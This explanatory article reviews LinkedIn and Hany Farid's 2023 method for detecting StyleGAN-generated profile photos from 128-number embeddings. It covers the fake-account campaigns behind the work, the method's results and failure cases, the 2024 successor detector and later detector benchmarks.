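# Detecting GAN-generated profile photos: the 2023 work of Mundra, Farid and LinkedIn researchers

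## Why LinkedIn needed a way to spot computer-made faces

*Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos from Compact Embeddings* is a short paper from June 2023 about detecting fake profile photos. Its authors are Shivansh Mundra, Gonzalo Porcile, Smit Marvaniya and James Verbus of LinkedIn, the professional social network, and Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. They built a detector for faces from StyleGAN, a family of image generators that makes photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist. The detector reduces each photo to 128 numbers. At its best, it caught 99.6% of StyleGAN faces while wrongly flagging 1% of real LinkedIn photos. It is also narrow, as a more basic version caught only 0.9% of faces from Stable Diffusion, which generates images in a different way.

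### GANs, diffusion models and detection rates

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives real photographs and the generator's pictures, and classifies each as real or synthetic. The generator is adjusted slightly after these classifications so that its next pictures look more like photographs. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) describe this loop as repeating until the discriminator can no longer tell the synthetic faces from the real ones. The generator then works without the discriminator, making a new face from each new set of random numbers.

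StyleGAN is a GAN that NVIDIA developed in three successive versions. Each StyleGAN model learns a single category of picture, so a model trained on faces can make only faces and can't be prompted for a particular scene. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney turn noise into a picture step by step, usually following a text prompt. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from much of the same team, gives the example of a diffusion image of a beekeeper painting a self-portrait, which a face-only GAN could not make. This limit hardly matters for a profile photo, which only needs to show a head. But StyleGAN also puts the eyes in the same place in every face, and the 2023 detector relies on this.

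A detector's true positive rate is the share of synthetic photos it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of real photos it wrongly flags. Both rates matter, because a detector that flagged every photo would have a true positive rate of 100% and be useless. Detectors usually give each photo a score, and whoever runs the detector picks the cut-off for flagging. With a stricter cut-off, the detector wrongly flags fewer real photos but misses more synthetic ones. Mundra and colleagues therefore hold the false positive rate at 1% for their own classifiers and compare the true positive rates. Even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms per million real photos, and LinkedIn had more than 900 million members in 2023.

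### Why fake accounts took up GAN faces

Social networks had a fake-account problem long before GANs. LinkedIn took action on 21.6 million fake accounts between January and June 2019, when it had about 645 million members. Facebook removed 2.2 billion in the first three months of that year. The people behind such accounts used to copy their profile pictures, often from a stock library or a stranger's page. Anyone who doubts a copied picture can run a reverse image search, which looks for other copies online, and may find the person it really shows.

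A GAN face is new, so a reverse image search usually finds no original. Goldstein and DiResta (2022), in *This salesperson does not exist*, count this among the main attractions of GAN faces for people who run fake accounts. Another attraction is that operators can fit the face to the community the account is supposed to join. Generated Photos, a website that offers GAN portraits, lets users select age, sex, ethnicity and emotion. None of this takes technical skill. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter verified the account of a congressional candidate invented by a 17-year-old, who took the face from This Person Does Not Exist, a site that shows a new GAN portrait every time the page reloads.

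The first large-scale use of computer-made faces that researchers knew of came to light on Facebook in December 2019. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, Gleicher (2019) announced that the company had removed 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts. People in Vietnam and the United States ran them, mainly to promote The BL, a US-based media company. Facebook linked the activity to Epoch Media Group, another US-based media company. On some of the accounts, the operators used AI-generated photos to pose as Americans so that they could join Groups and post The BL's material there.

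The analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) had studied part of the network before the takedown and called it "Operation Fake Face Swarm". DFRLab (2019) reported dozens of accounts with AI-generated faces, a minority of the 610. Other fake accounts in the network used pictures from elsewhere online, which sometimes didn't match the sex of the persona. Facebook removed the network because its operators coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to mislead people about who they were, not because of the AI-generated faces.

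Three years later the practice was routine. According to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022), Meta, Facebook's parent company, found computer-generated profile pictures in more than two-thirds of the influence operations that it took down that year. (The figure counts operations, not accounts, so it leaves open how many of the fake profiles had such a picture.)

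### A thousand invented salespeople

All of these were political operations, or close to it, but LinkedIn's problem turned out to be more mundane. On 13 December 2021 Renée DiResta, who studied disinformation at the Stanford Internet Observatory, received a LinkedIn message from "Keenan Ramsey", supposedly a sales representative at the communications software company RingCentral. The message mentioned a LinkedIn group they shared, then pitched the software. DiResta would have ignored it if not for the photo, according to MPR News' *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake*. Ramsey wore only one earring, bits of hair disappeared and reappeared, the background was blurred, and the eyes were right in the middle of the image.

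An identical message arrived from another supposed RingCentral employee whose photo also looked synthetic. Then a real RingCentral employee emailed to follow up on Ramsey's message. But Ramsey was not a real employee. RingCentral had no record of such a person working there, and New York University had no record of the degree on the profile. DiResta and a Stanford colleague, Josh Goldstein, found the same face with a different background on the Generated Photos site. A GAN face can therefore have a traceable source if the operator picks it from a public catalogue.

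Goldstein and DiResta then looked for more, starting with LinkedIn's list of people who said they worked at RingCentral. Dozens of accounts in sales roles there had similar portraits with the eyes in the same position. LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" recommendations on those profiles led them to suspicious profiles at other companies, and they searched those companies' staff lists too. They also used Google to find firms that advertised AI-made LinkedIn personas, and checked who claimed to work there.

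They stopped at 1,003 accounts, although they were still seeing new ones, because they thought that was enough to prove the problem existed. The accounts listed at least 63 current employers, though the broadcaster NPR, which investigated alongside the researchers, counted more than 70. The profiles claimed degrees from over 250 universities, and 53 listed New York University. Together, the accounts had liked more than 60,000 posts. NPR asked 28 universities about 57 of the profiles, and none of the 21 that replied could find the supposed graduates.

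The fake accounts were used for lead generation, or finding potential customers. A fake account sends the opening message, and if the target shows interest, a real salesperson takes over. LinkedIn limits how many messages one account can send, so a company with a dozen invented representatives can reach far more people than its real staff could. Some firms sold this as a service. One, LIA, offered hundreds of "AI-generated avatars" at $300 a month each. RingCentral said an outside vendor had created the profiles without its approval, and several other companies also pointed to outside marketers. NPR found nothing illegal and could not establish who had made the profiles.

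Goldstein and DiResta sent the 975 photos they had managed to archive to Sensity AI, a company with its own GAN detector. Its model gave 968 of them a probability above 90% of being GAN images and attributed the overwhelming majority to StyleGAN2. The researchers could not audit that model, but together with the missing employees and graduates, the result is convincing evidence that the faces were synthetic. The study can't be used to estimate how common such accounts were, because the researchers picked out the faces by eye and would have missed any without a visible flaw. The sample of about a thousand accounts that had got past LinkedIn's defences is also tiny next to the more than 15 million fake accounts that LinkedIn removed in the first half of 2021, most of them at sign-up.

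Goldstein and DiResta urged LinkedIn to run detection models on photos when someone opens an account or posts a new picture, and to keep updating those models as GANs improved. They suggested that staff review flagged accounts by hand, to avoid punishing real members for a detector's mistakes. They also proposed an explicit policy on AI-generated photos and an option for companies to be notified of, or verify, people who claim to work for them. LinkedIn removed the profiles that broke its rules and said it was already working on models to catch computer-generated images. In 2022 it announced one that scans profile photos.

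### Whether people can see the difference

Automatic screening would matter less if ordinary members could spot synthetic faces as DiResta did. Farid and Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, had tested this ability in experiments published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They took 400 StyleGAN2 faces, varied in age, gender and race, and matched each with a similar-looking photo of a real person. In one experiment, 315 paid participants each judged 128 of the 800 faces, one at a time, as real or synthetic. They were right 48.2% of the time on average, while chance would give 50%. Another 219 people, who first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and were told after every answer whether it was correct, averaged 59.0%.

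Another 223 people rated the trustworthiness of faces on a scale from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. The gap is small but statistically significant. Smiling does not explain it, because more of the real faces were smiling, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces are closer to the average face, which people tend to trust.

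DiResta and Goldstein could pick out a thousand fakes by eye, while participants in the experiment did no better than chance. One reason is that DiResta and Goldstein had more practice. Another is probably that the experiment's real photos came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the same public collection of portraits used to train StyleGAN2. Those portraits are cropped to a standard position, so every face in the test, real or fake, had its eyes in roughly the same place. LinkedIn members crop their own pictures, so centred eyes there are a useful clue that a photo is fake.

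These results are from 2022, and people sometimes do better now. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time about portraits from newer generators, though the best AI models now do better than even the youngest of them. Training can also work better than it did in 2022. ANU Reporter's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes a method that teaches people to look at a face's overall qualities, such as symmetry and memorability, instead of particular flaws. Every participant got better at spotting StyleGAN faces, and the best were nearly perfect. Still, a platform can hardly train hundreds of millions of members, and somebody glancing at a connection request doesn't study the photo as a test participant would.

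### How Farid came to work with LinkedIn

Nightingale and Farid concluded that researchers should turn to computational methods, and Farid went on to develop one with LinkedIn's Trust Data team. LinkedIn's *Detecting AI-Generated Profile Photos* credits the partnership to LinkedIn Scholars, a programme that brings in academics to work with the company. Farid and the team presented the result on 18 June 2023 at a media forensics workshop of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the field's main meetings. Their paper and the follow-up by Porcile and colleagues both list Farid under LinkedIn as well as Berkeley, so neither is an independent audit of the company's defences.

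Goldstein and DiResta had searched by hand, partly because LinkedIn gave researchers no convenient way to study its accounts. Mundra and colleagues, working from inside the company, could compare faces they knew to be synthetic with 100,000 real profile photos. The real photos came from members who had been active on at least 30 days and had not set off any of LinkedIn's fake-account detectors.

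## How the detector works and what it scored

### Why StyleGAN faces line up

If you average hundreds of photos pixel by pixel, whatever sits in the same place in all of them stays sharp and the rest blurs. Mundra and colleagues did this with 400 StyleGAN2 faces from a demographically diverse pool and got a clear face with almost perfectly focused eyes. The average of 400 real LinkedIn profile photos was a blur. StyleGAN faces have their eyes in the same position and the same distance apart. They also show little below the neck, whereas real profile photos tend to include the shoulders and upper body.

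The regularity comes from the training photos. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN and Flickr-Faces-HQ, a dataset of 70,000 cropped and aligned portraits. During training, the discriminator compared the generator's pictures only with aligned faces, so it could easily have classified a face with its eyes in a different position as synthetic. Farid suggests in *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* that the alignment was intentional, to get consistently realistic results.

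A GAN can also be trained on unaligned photos. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), the StyleGAN3 paper, describes NVIDIA's unaligned version of the collection, and *Controlling the Output of a Generative Model by Latent Feature Vector Shifting* (2023) reports using a ready-made StyleGAN3 model trained on it. Mundra and colleagues used the aligned StyleGAN3 model, so their results don't cover the unaligned one.

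Researchers outside LinkedIn have confirmed the regularity. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) used face-recognition software to locate the eyes in 10,000 faces from Generated Photos and in the profile pictures of 1,420 fake Twitter accounts. The eyes were in the same two spots in both sets but scattered in random Twitter profile pictures. However, eye position alone does not prove that a face is GAN-generated. A cut-off that caught 99.4% of the fake accounts' pictures also flagged 1,181 of 254,275 random accounts, or about 1.3% of those where the software found a face. Two of the researchers checked the 1,181 by hand and agreed on only 113 as likely GAN faces.

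### Between two kinds of image forensics

Farid's 2022 review, *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, divides the methods for detecting synthetic images into two categories. Artifact-based methods test for a known flaw. For example, a real person's eyes normally reflect the same surroundings, but the reflections in a GAN face often differ between the eyes. Such a flaw is easy to explain and fairly hard to disguise with small changes to the pixels, but later generators may no longer produce it.

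Learning-based methods train a machine-learning system on a large set of real and synthetic images, and the system learns for itself how to tell them apart. It can pick up traces that no person would notice, but it often needs a great deal of data and may fail on generators that were not in its training set. It can also be easy to fool, as Farid shows with the congressional candidate invented by a 17-year-old. The detector from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) rated the candidate's photo 87% fake. After Farid and Nicholas Carlini added a pattern too faint to see, the same detector rated it 99% real.

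Mundra and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid because they identified the alignment themselves, then used machine learning to measure it. Since they knew what to look for, they needed only a few thousand faces and very simple classifiers. However, the method depends on a single regularity in the images from one family of generators.

### The photos and their preparation

The 100,000 real photos were publicly accessible profile pictures that members uploaded between January 2019 and December 2022. Porcile and colleagues, who later sampled photos by the same rules, write that they are confident the photos are real because of the age and activity of the accounts. They also mention that some of the pictures contain no face. A few GAN faces could be among the real photos, since Goldstein and DiResta's thousand accounts also got past LinkedIn's defences. If the detector flagged such a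 face, it would count as a false alarm and make the detector look slightly worse than it is.

For the synthetic side, the team took 10,000 faces from each of the three StyleGAN versions. All of them used a truncation setting of 0.5, which needs some explanation. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into a code of 512 numbers, and this code determines the face. Averaging many codes gives the code of an "average" face. Truncation then pulls each new code towards that average:

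new code = average code + ψ × (original code − average code)

With ψ = 1 the codes are unchanged, and with ψ = 0 every code produces the same average face. A value of 0.5 halves each code's distance from the average. Mundra and colleagues chose 0.5 because the resulting faces have few visible flaws but still vary in age, gender and ethnicity.

This choice probably made the faces easier to detect. According to *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023), truncation at 0.5 significantly reduces the variety of StyleGAN2 images. A classifier trained on truncated images from one copy of StyleGAN2 could also detect truncated images from a separately trained copy. This was harder without truncation. A higher StyleGAN truncation setting produces more varied faces, and Mundra and colleagues report no results for those.

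They also collected 10,000 faces from Generated Photos, which trains its own GAN on tens of thousands of studio portraits. With Stable Diffusion they made 1,500 more, 50 for each of 30 combinations of age, ethnicity and sex, and removed obvious failures by hand. They used both sets only to test the detector on other generators, where it did worse or failed outright.

The team then converted every image, real or synthetic, to grayscale, shrank it to 128 by 128 pixels and rescaled its brightness to run from 0 to 1. This turned each image into a list of 16,384 numbers. These steps removed most of the colour and fine detail, such as skin texture, but preserved the layout of the head.

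### Rebuilding a face from 128 patterns

Principal components analysis, or PCA, finds the few basic patterns whose weighted sums best rebuild a set of images. Mundra and colleagues ran it on 5,000 faces from each StyleGAN version and kept the other 5,000 for testing. No real photos went into this step. It works as follows:

1. Average the training faces to get the mean face, μ, and subtract it from each of them.
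2. Find the pattern b₁ that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between the faces. Then find b₂, which accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and continue up to b₁₂₈. Each pattern is itself an image of 16,384 numbers.
3. Take a new photo x and work out how much of each pattern it contains. To get the weight αⱼ, subtract the mean face from x, multiply the result by bⱼ pixel by pixel, and add up the products.
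4. Rebuild the photo from the patterns: y = μ + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₁₂₈b₁₂₈.
5. Measure the reconstruction error, ‖x − y‖. This means squaring the difference between x and y at every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

The 128 weights are the photo's embedding. The patterns capture the ways in which StyleGAN faces differ from one another, and eye position is not one of them. A StyleGAN face is therefore easy to rebuild, while a real photo with the head off to one side comes out badly. The errors for real photos are larger across the whole image and especially around the eyes, as Farid shows with averages over 400 faces of each kind. So a small error is the suspicious sign here. (Most uses of reconstruction error work the other way round, with a model of normal images and an alarm for large errors.)

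An invented example with four-pixel images shows the arithmetic. The pixels are the left eye, right eye, left cheek and right cheek. In this example, the mean synthetic face is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6), with dark eyes and lighter cheeks. The only pattern is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which brightens or darkens the whole face.

- **A synthetic face, (0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8).** Subtracting the mean leaves (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2). The weight is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.3, so the rebuilt face is the mean plus 0.15 everywhere, or (0.35, 0.35, 0.75, 0.75). Each pixel is off by 0.05, and the error is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1.
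- **A real photo, (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2).** This person sits lower in the frame, so the dark eyes fall where the cheeks should be. Subtracting the mean leaves (0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4), which gives a weight of 0. The rebuilt image is just the mean face. Each pixel is off by 0.4, and the error is √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8.

With a cut-off of 0.3, the detector would flag the synthetic face and pass the real one.

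In the experiments, the team set the cut-off so that 1% of the real photos fell below it. For PCA, the cut-off was an error of 10.1, which is a typical difference of about 0.08 per pixel over 16,384 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The autoencoder

The team then tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Theirs had 16,384 inputs, a middle layer of 128 units that holds the code, and 16,384 outputs. Training adjusted its roughly 4.2 million weights to make the output match the input as closely as possible. As with PCA, the team trained it on 5,000 faces from each StyleGAN version and no real photos.

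The autoencoder differs from PCA mainly in that each middle unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. This lets it represent relationships between pixels that a weighted sum can't. On average, it caught eight percentage points more of the synthetic faces than PCA did.

The table lists each method's true positive rate on unaltered StyleGAN faces. A dash means Mundra and colleagues give no figure.

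| Method | False positive rate | StyleGAN1 | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, reconstruction error | 1% | 71.7% | 82.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 1% | 79.7% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| PCA, logistic regression | 1% | – | – | – | 99.6% |
| Autoencoder, logistic regression | 1% | – | – | – | 99.5% |
| Fourier, reconstruction error | 1% | – | – | 3.5% | – |
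| Detector of Wang and colleagues | 3.3% | 60.1% | 46.8% | 9.6% | – |

Mundra and colleagues take the PCA scores as a sign that StyleGAN faces became less varied as they became more realistic. The scores for StyleGAN1 and StyleGAN2 fit that interpretation, but both methods scored lower on StyleGAN3 than on StyleGAN2. A single model for all three versions also did somewhat worse than separate models, presumably because the same 128 numbers had to represent more varied faces.

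### Using the 128 numbers directly

Reconstruction error alone misses between 8% and 29% of the synthetic faces, a high rate for a detector tested on the same generators it was trained on. The large improvement came from logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 128 numbers in the embedding by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns s into a probability that the photo is synthetic.

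The team used 15,000 StyleGAN faces, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The test set had 3,000 synthetic faces, so a 99.6% detection rate means the classifier missed about 12. The team appears to have used the same 15,000 faces to find the PCA patterns. If so, the test faces weren't used to train the logistic regression, but they did help determine those patterns. This probably made little difference, because there were so many faces and only 128 patterns.

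The 128 numbers separate the photos much better than the error does because the error measures only how well the patterns fit a photo and ignores the weights needed to make them fit. In the invented example, a washed-out real photo with the values (0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0) is exactly the mean face plus 0.4 everywhere. The single pattern rebuilds it perfectly, so a detector based on error would flag it as synthetic. But its weight is 0.8. If no synthetic face had a weight above 0.4, a detector that used the weight could tell that the photo was not one of them.

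Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, showed this problem using handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder only on zeros, and it rebuilt some other digits with less error than 48% or more of the zeros in the test set. When they also measured how far each digit's embedding was from that of a typical zero, the false positive rate fell from 8.8% to 1.4%. The extra measure usually helped, but not for every digit. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports similar failures on tabular data and common image benchmarks, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) describes the causes as still poorly understood.

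Another advantage of logistic regression is that it also learns from real photos. PCA and the autoencoder learned only from synthetic faces, so nothing in their training favoured the features that best separate the two groups. Mundra and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from the extra information in the embedding and how much from training on both kinds of photo. My guess is that both matter.

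### A control, and the effect of embedding size

The team tested whether any form of compression would rebuild StyleGAN faces more accurately than profile photos, simply because StyleGAN faces are simpler images. They used a Fourier transform, a fixed method that describes any image as a sum of waves and isn't specific to faces. They kept a 12-by-12 block of the lowest frequencies, or 144 numbers, and rebuilt each photo from those. At a 1% false positive rate, this method caught only 3.5% of StyleGAN3 faces, compared with 79.1% for PCA. Results for the other two StyleGAN versions were similar.

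The control is good evidence that the reconstruction error works because the patterns come from StyleGAN faces. It is weaker evidence about the 99.6% result, because the team reports no logistic regression on the 144 Fourier numbers. Even a very blurry image can show roughly where the eyes are, so a classifier trained on both kinds of photo might also do well with the Fourier numbers.

The team called its choice of 128 patterns somewhat arbitrary. Using reconstruction error alone, PCA caught 57.5% of the StyleGAN3 faces with 8 patterns and 86.0% with 512, and the gains levelled off after 256. Adding patterns can't help indefinitely, because a model with as many numbers in its code as in the image could learn to copy any picture, as Denouden and colleagues point out for autoencoders. The error would then no longer distinguish one kind of image from another.

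With 2, 4 and 6 patterns, the true positive rates were 68.8%, 80% and 70.3%, all unexpectedly higher than with 8. Four patterns also did slightly better than 128. Mundra and colleagues suggest that the first few patterns mostly describe the eye region, and that they reconstruct synthetic faces poorly but real photos, whose eyes are in other positions, even worse. Adding patterns that describe other parts of the image reduces the error for both groups, which at first narrows the gap between them. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. Logistic regression failed completely on these tiny embeddings, so they don't offer an easy way to make the detector smaller.

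### The comparison with a general-purpose detector

Mundra and colleagues also ran Wang and colleagues' detector on their photos. It caught 60.1% of StyleGAN1 faces, 46.8% of StyleGAN2 faces and 9.6% of StyleGAN3 faces, while wrongly flagging 3.3% of the real photos. With a cut-off strict enough to match the new method's 1% false-positive rate, it would have caught even fewer generated faces.

The gap is large, but the two detectors had very different tasks. Wang and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one generator would work on others. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 720,000 images in 20 categories, from aeroplanes to sofas. Half the images were real and half came from ProGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN. Their detector was therefore not trained on any StyleGAN images, and it did not specialise in faces. The team behind the new method trained and tested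 it on faces from the same generators.

The kind of photo also affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested their detector on 1,000 real and 1,000 StyleGAN faces from a website, it classified 83.6% correctly, but only 74.9% after they shrank the images to 256 pixels. Mundra and colleagues don't specify whether they gave it full-size colour photos or the 128-pixel grayscale versions, and the grayscale versions would have put it at a serious disadvantage. They also didn't retrain it on StyleGAN faces and LinkedIn photos, which would have made the comparison fairer.

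## Where the detector fails and what the team built next

### Faces from other generators

The 99.6% result and the other high scores come from StyleGAN faces only. Mundra and colleagues also tested the autoencoder they had trained on StyleGAN3 on two other sets of faces, using reconstruction error and a 1% false positive rate. It detected 68.2% of the faces from Generated Photos, compared with 86.0% of StyleGAN3 faces. It detected only 0.9% of the 1,500 Stable Diffusion faces, which is no better than chance, since the same cut-off flags 1% of real photos.

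Generated Photos' GAN also puts the eyes in the same two spots every time, as Yang and colleagues later confirmed, which probably explains why the detector partly works on its images. But the GAN was trained on studio portraits. These probably differ from StyleGAN's training photos in lighting and framing, and any such difference adds to the reconstruction error.

Stable Diffusion did not learn from a collection of aligned faces, so its training does not lead it to put the eyes in a fixed place. The autoencoder rebuilds Stable Diffusion portraits about as badly as real photos. Mundra and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, which they take as a sign that their method measures a specific property of GAN faces. That seems right, since a detector of synthetic images in general should have caught more than 0.9% of these portraits.

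The researchers do not report testing the 99.6% classifier on Generated Photos or Stable Diffusion faces. Logistic regression might well catch more of the Generated Photos faces, because it improved the results on StyleGAN so much. There is less reason to expect an improvement on Stable Diffusion, because the classifier learned to separate aligned faces from varied profile photos, and diffusion portraits vary in alignment as profile photos do.

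### Cropped faces

A detector that depends on where the eyes are may also fail on a cropped StyleGAN face. The team thought resizing, recompression and added noise were less likely to cause trouble, because the method already works on small grayscale images. The team tested only cropping, by retraining both models on randomly cropped and rescaled StyleGAN3 faces.

After cropping, at a 1% false positive rate, reconstruction error caught 22.7% of the generated faces with PCA (down from 79.1%) and 38.8% with the autoencoder (down from 86.0%). Logistic regression did much better, at 77.9% and 78.8%, but still missed about one face in five, far more than without cropping.

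Mundra and colleagues call this the major weakness of their approach, but they argue that StyleGAN faces already fill most of the frame, so a more tightly cropped one may look odd as a profile photo. They add that they used only very basic classifiers, and that more sophisticated ones might learn to tolerate changes in position and size.

The first point is plausible, although the team did not test whether people would notice anything odd. The problem with the second is that a classifier that ignores the position of the face would need some other evidence that a photo is fake.

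### The 2024 successor

Porcile and colleagues presented the team's next detector on 18 June 2024, about a year after the first. It no longer relied on alignment and had to learn identifying features in a much wider range of faces.

The detector that Porcile and colleagues built uses EfficientNet-B1, an image-recognition network with 7.8 million parameters, already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos. They left those parameters unchanged and trained only the scoring layers on top, which have another 6.8 million. The detector takes a colour photo of 512 by 512 pixels, 16 times as many pixels as the earlier detector, and scores it from 0 (probably real) to 1 (probably synthetic).

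The training set had 30,000 real LinkedIn photos and 30,000 synthetic faces. Half of the synthetic faces came from the three StyleGAN versions and half from diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and DALL-E 2). The team then tested the detector on new faces from these six generators and on faces from four others, with the false positive rate at 0.5%, half the earlier rate.

| Generator | Type | Used in training | True positive rate |
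|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN1 | GAN | Yes | 98.9% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | Yes | 99.5% |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN | Yes | 99.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Diffusion | Yes | 93.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Diffusion | Yes | 94.9% |
| DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | Yes | 99.2% |
| EG3D | GAN | No | 99.5% |
| Generated Photos | GAN | No | 95.4% |
| Midjourney | Diffusion | No | 19.4% |

On average, the detector caught 98.0% of faces from the known generators and 84.5% from the unseen ones. The fourth unseen generator was Stable Diffusion XL, for which Porcile and colleagues give no separate figure. If all four had counted equally, even a perfect score on Stable Diffusion XL would have raised the average to only 78.6%. Midjourney must therefore have had a smaller weight, and the 84.5% is a poor guide to how well the detector would do on the next new generator.

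The two unseen generators with high scores are both GANs, and EG3D is a close relative of StyleGAN that models the head in three dimensions. The team had made the EG3D faces with random head poses, so varied poses evidently did not prevent detection. Training on three other diffusion models did not help much with Midjourney, which is also a diffusion model. Porcile and colleagues expect that adding the missed images to the training set would fix such gaps, which may be true, but someone has to notice the new generator first.

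Porcile and colleagues also tried an existing detector that looks for regular patterns in an image's frequencies. It caught 23.8% of the faces from the six known generators at a 0.5% false positive rate, although its developers had reported about 90% on their own data. The team suspects that real LinkedIn photos are more varied and difficult than the photos in the original test.

They write that the 2023 method caught 86.0% of Generated Photos faces, but Mundra and colleagues reported 68.2%. This is probably a copying error, because 86.0% is the 2023 result for the same autoencoder on StyleGAN3 faces. With the original figure, the new detector's lead on Generated Photos is 27 percentage points instead of 9, though the 68.2% comes from reconstruction error alone.

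### What the new network learned

A large network can score well by detecting faint traces of how a generator builds its images, but these traces may disappear when someone shrinks or recompresses the file. Porcile and colleagues argue that their network instead learned something about the structure of faces.

The detector flagged none of 3,750 synthetic images without faces, such as cars, cats and bedrooms, even when they came from generators in the training set. This suggests that it doesn't rely on a generator's noise pattern, since a detector that did should have caught some of them. But Porcile and colleagues point out that a few of the real training photos contained no face, while all of the synthetic ones showed faces. The network could have learned that a picture without a face is real, which would be enough to explain this result.

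The tests with small images are more convincing. Shrinking an image to 128 by 128 pixels removes most of its fine traces, yet the network still caught 91.9% of the faces when the team trained and tested it at that size. At 32 by 32 pixels, it caught 44.1%. But the network trained on full-size images lost accuracy fairly quickly on photos that the team had shrunk and enlarged again, so it probably did use some fine detail. Compression did less damage. A network trained on images of varying quality caught 88.0% at a JPEG quality of 60 out of 100.

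The team also turned the test faces upside down, because people find upside-down faces much harder to process. The detection rate fell from 98.0% to 77.7%, while mirroring the faces left to right did not change the rate. This suggests that the network relies partly on how the face is arranged. But it still caught more than three-quarters of the upside-down faces, and a network trained on upright photos might do worse on any upside-down picture.

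Finally, the team used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score. The most important pixels were mainly on the face and other areas of skin. The detector may have learned facial structure, or it may have learned what synthetic skin looks like. The tests make it unlikely that the detector relies only on a noise fingerprint, but they don't identify what it responds to.

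### Detectors and the generators of 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because much newer generators are available. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing CLIP and DINO*, tested six face detectors on 8,807 faces from eight recent generators, including GPT-image2 and FLUX.2-max. The detectors had been trained on 2.2 million images from public deepfake collections, none of them made by these eight generators.

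The test measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic image a higher score than a random real one. An AUC of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The six detectors had AUCs between 32.8 and 60.0, and most of them tended to rate the new synthetic faces as more real than the real photos. Zou and colleagues' own detector caught only 8.6% of the faces.

After retraining on five synthetic faces per generator and an equal number of real photos, the same detector caught 94.5% of synthetic faces. With 100 per generator, it caught 99.6%. These figures may be too optimistic. The real photos came from the older deepfake collections and most of the synthetic ones from online galleries, so the detector could have learned to tell the sources apart in addition to telling real faces from synthetic ones.

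The pattern is similar for images in general. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and matched them with an equal number of real ones. They tested 15 published detectors as released, and none was right more than 55.4% of the time. The detector by Wang and colleagues that the LinkedIn team had used for comparison in 2023 was one of the 15. It caught 9.4% of the synthetic images and was right 52.8% of the time overall.

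Retraining on 12,660 of the new images raised the detector's accuracy to 84.8%, not far below the 88.5% of the best detector in the study. The old design was evidently still usable, and its training data had been the main problem. This supports the suspicion that the 2023 comparison would have been closer if Mundra and colleagues had retrained the detector. But on two outside collections of recent images, the retrained detector was only 66.1% and 68.0% accurate. Ding and colleagues' detector, the overall winner, scored 69.8% and 68.3%.

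Detectors trained on diffusion images can also struggle with GANs. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It scored 99.8% on images from that generator but 50.0%, or chance, on images from BigGAN, an older GAN. A stronger network trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 74.0% on StyleGAN2 images. Cao and colleagues raised this to 90.4% by adjusting the generator to produce images that fooled the detector, then training the detector on those images.

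Some recent results on unfamiliar generators are better. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a detector with an average AUC of 93.4 on 14 generators, all newer than the benchmark its developers used to choose the final version. Four competing detectors with the same training scored between 82.5 and 88.8. But AUC covers every cut-off, so it doesn't measure how many generated images a detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

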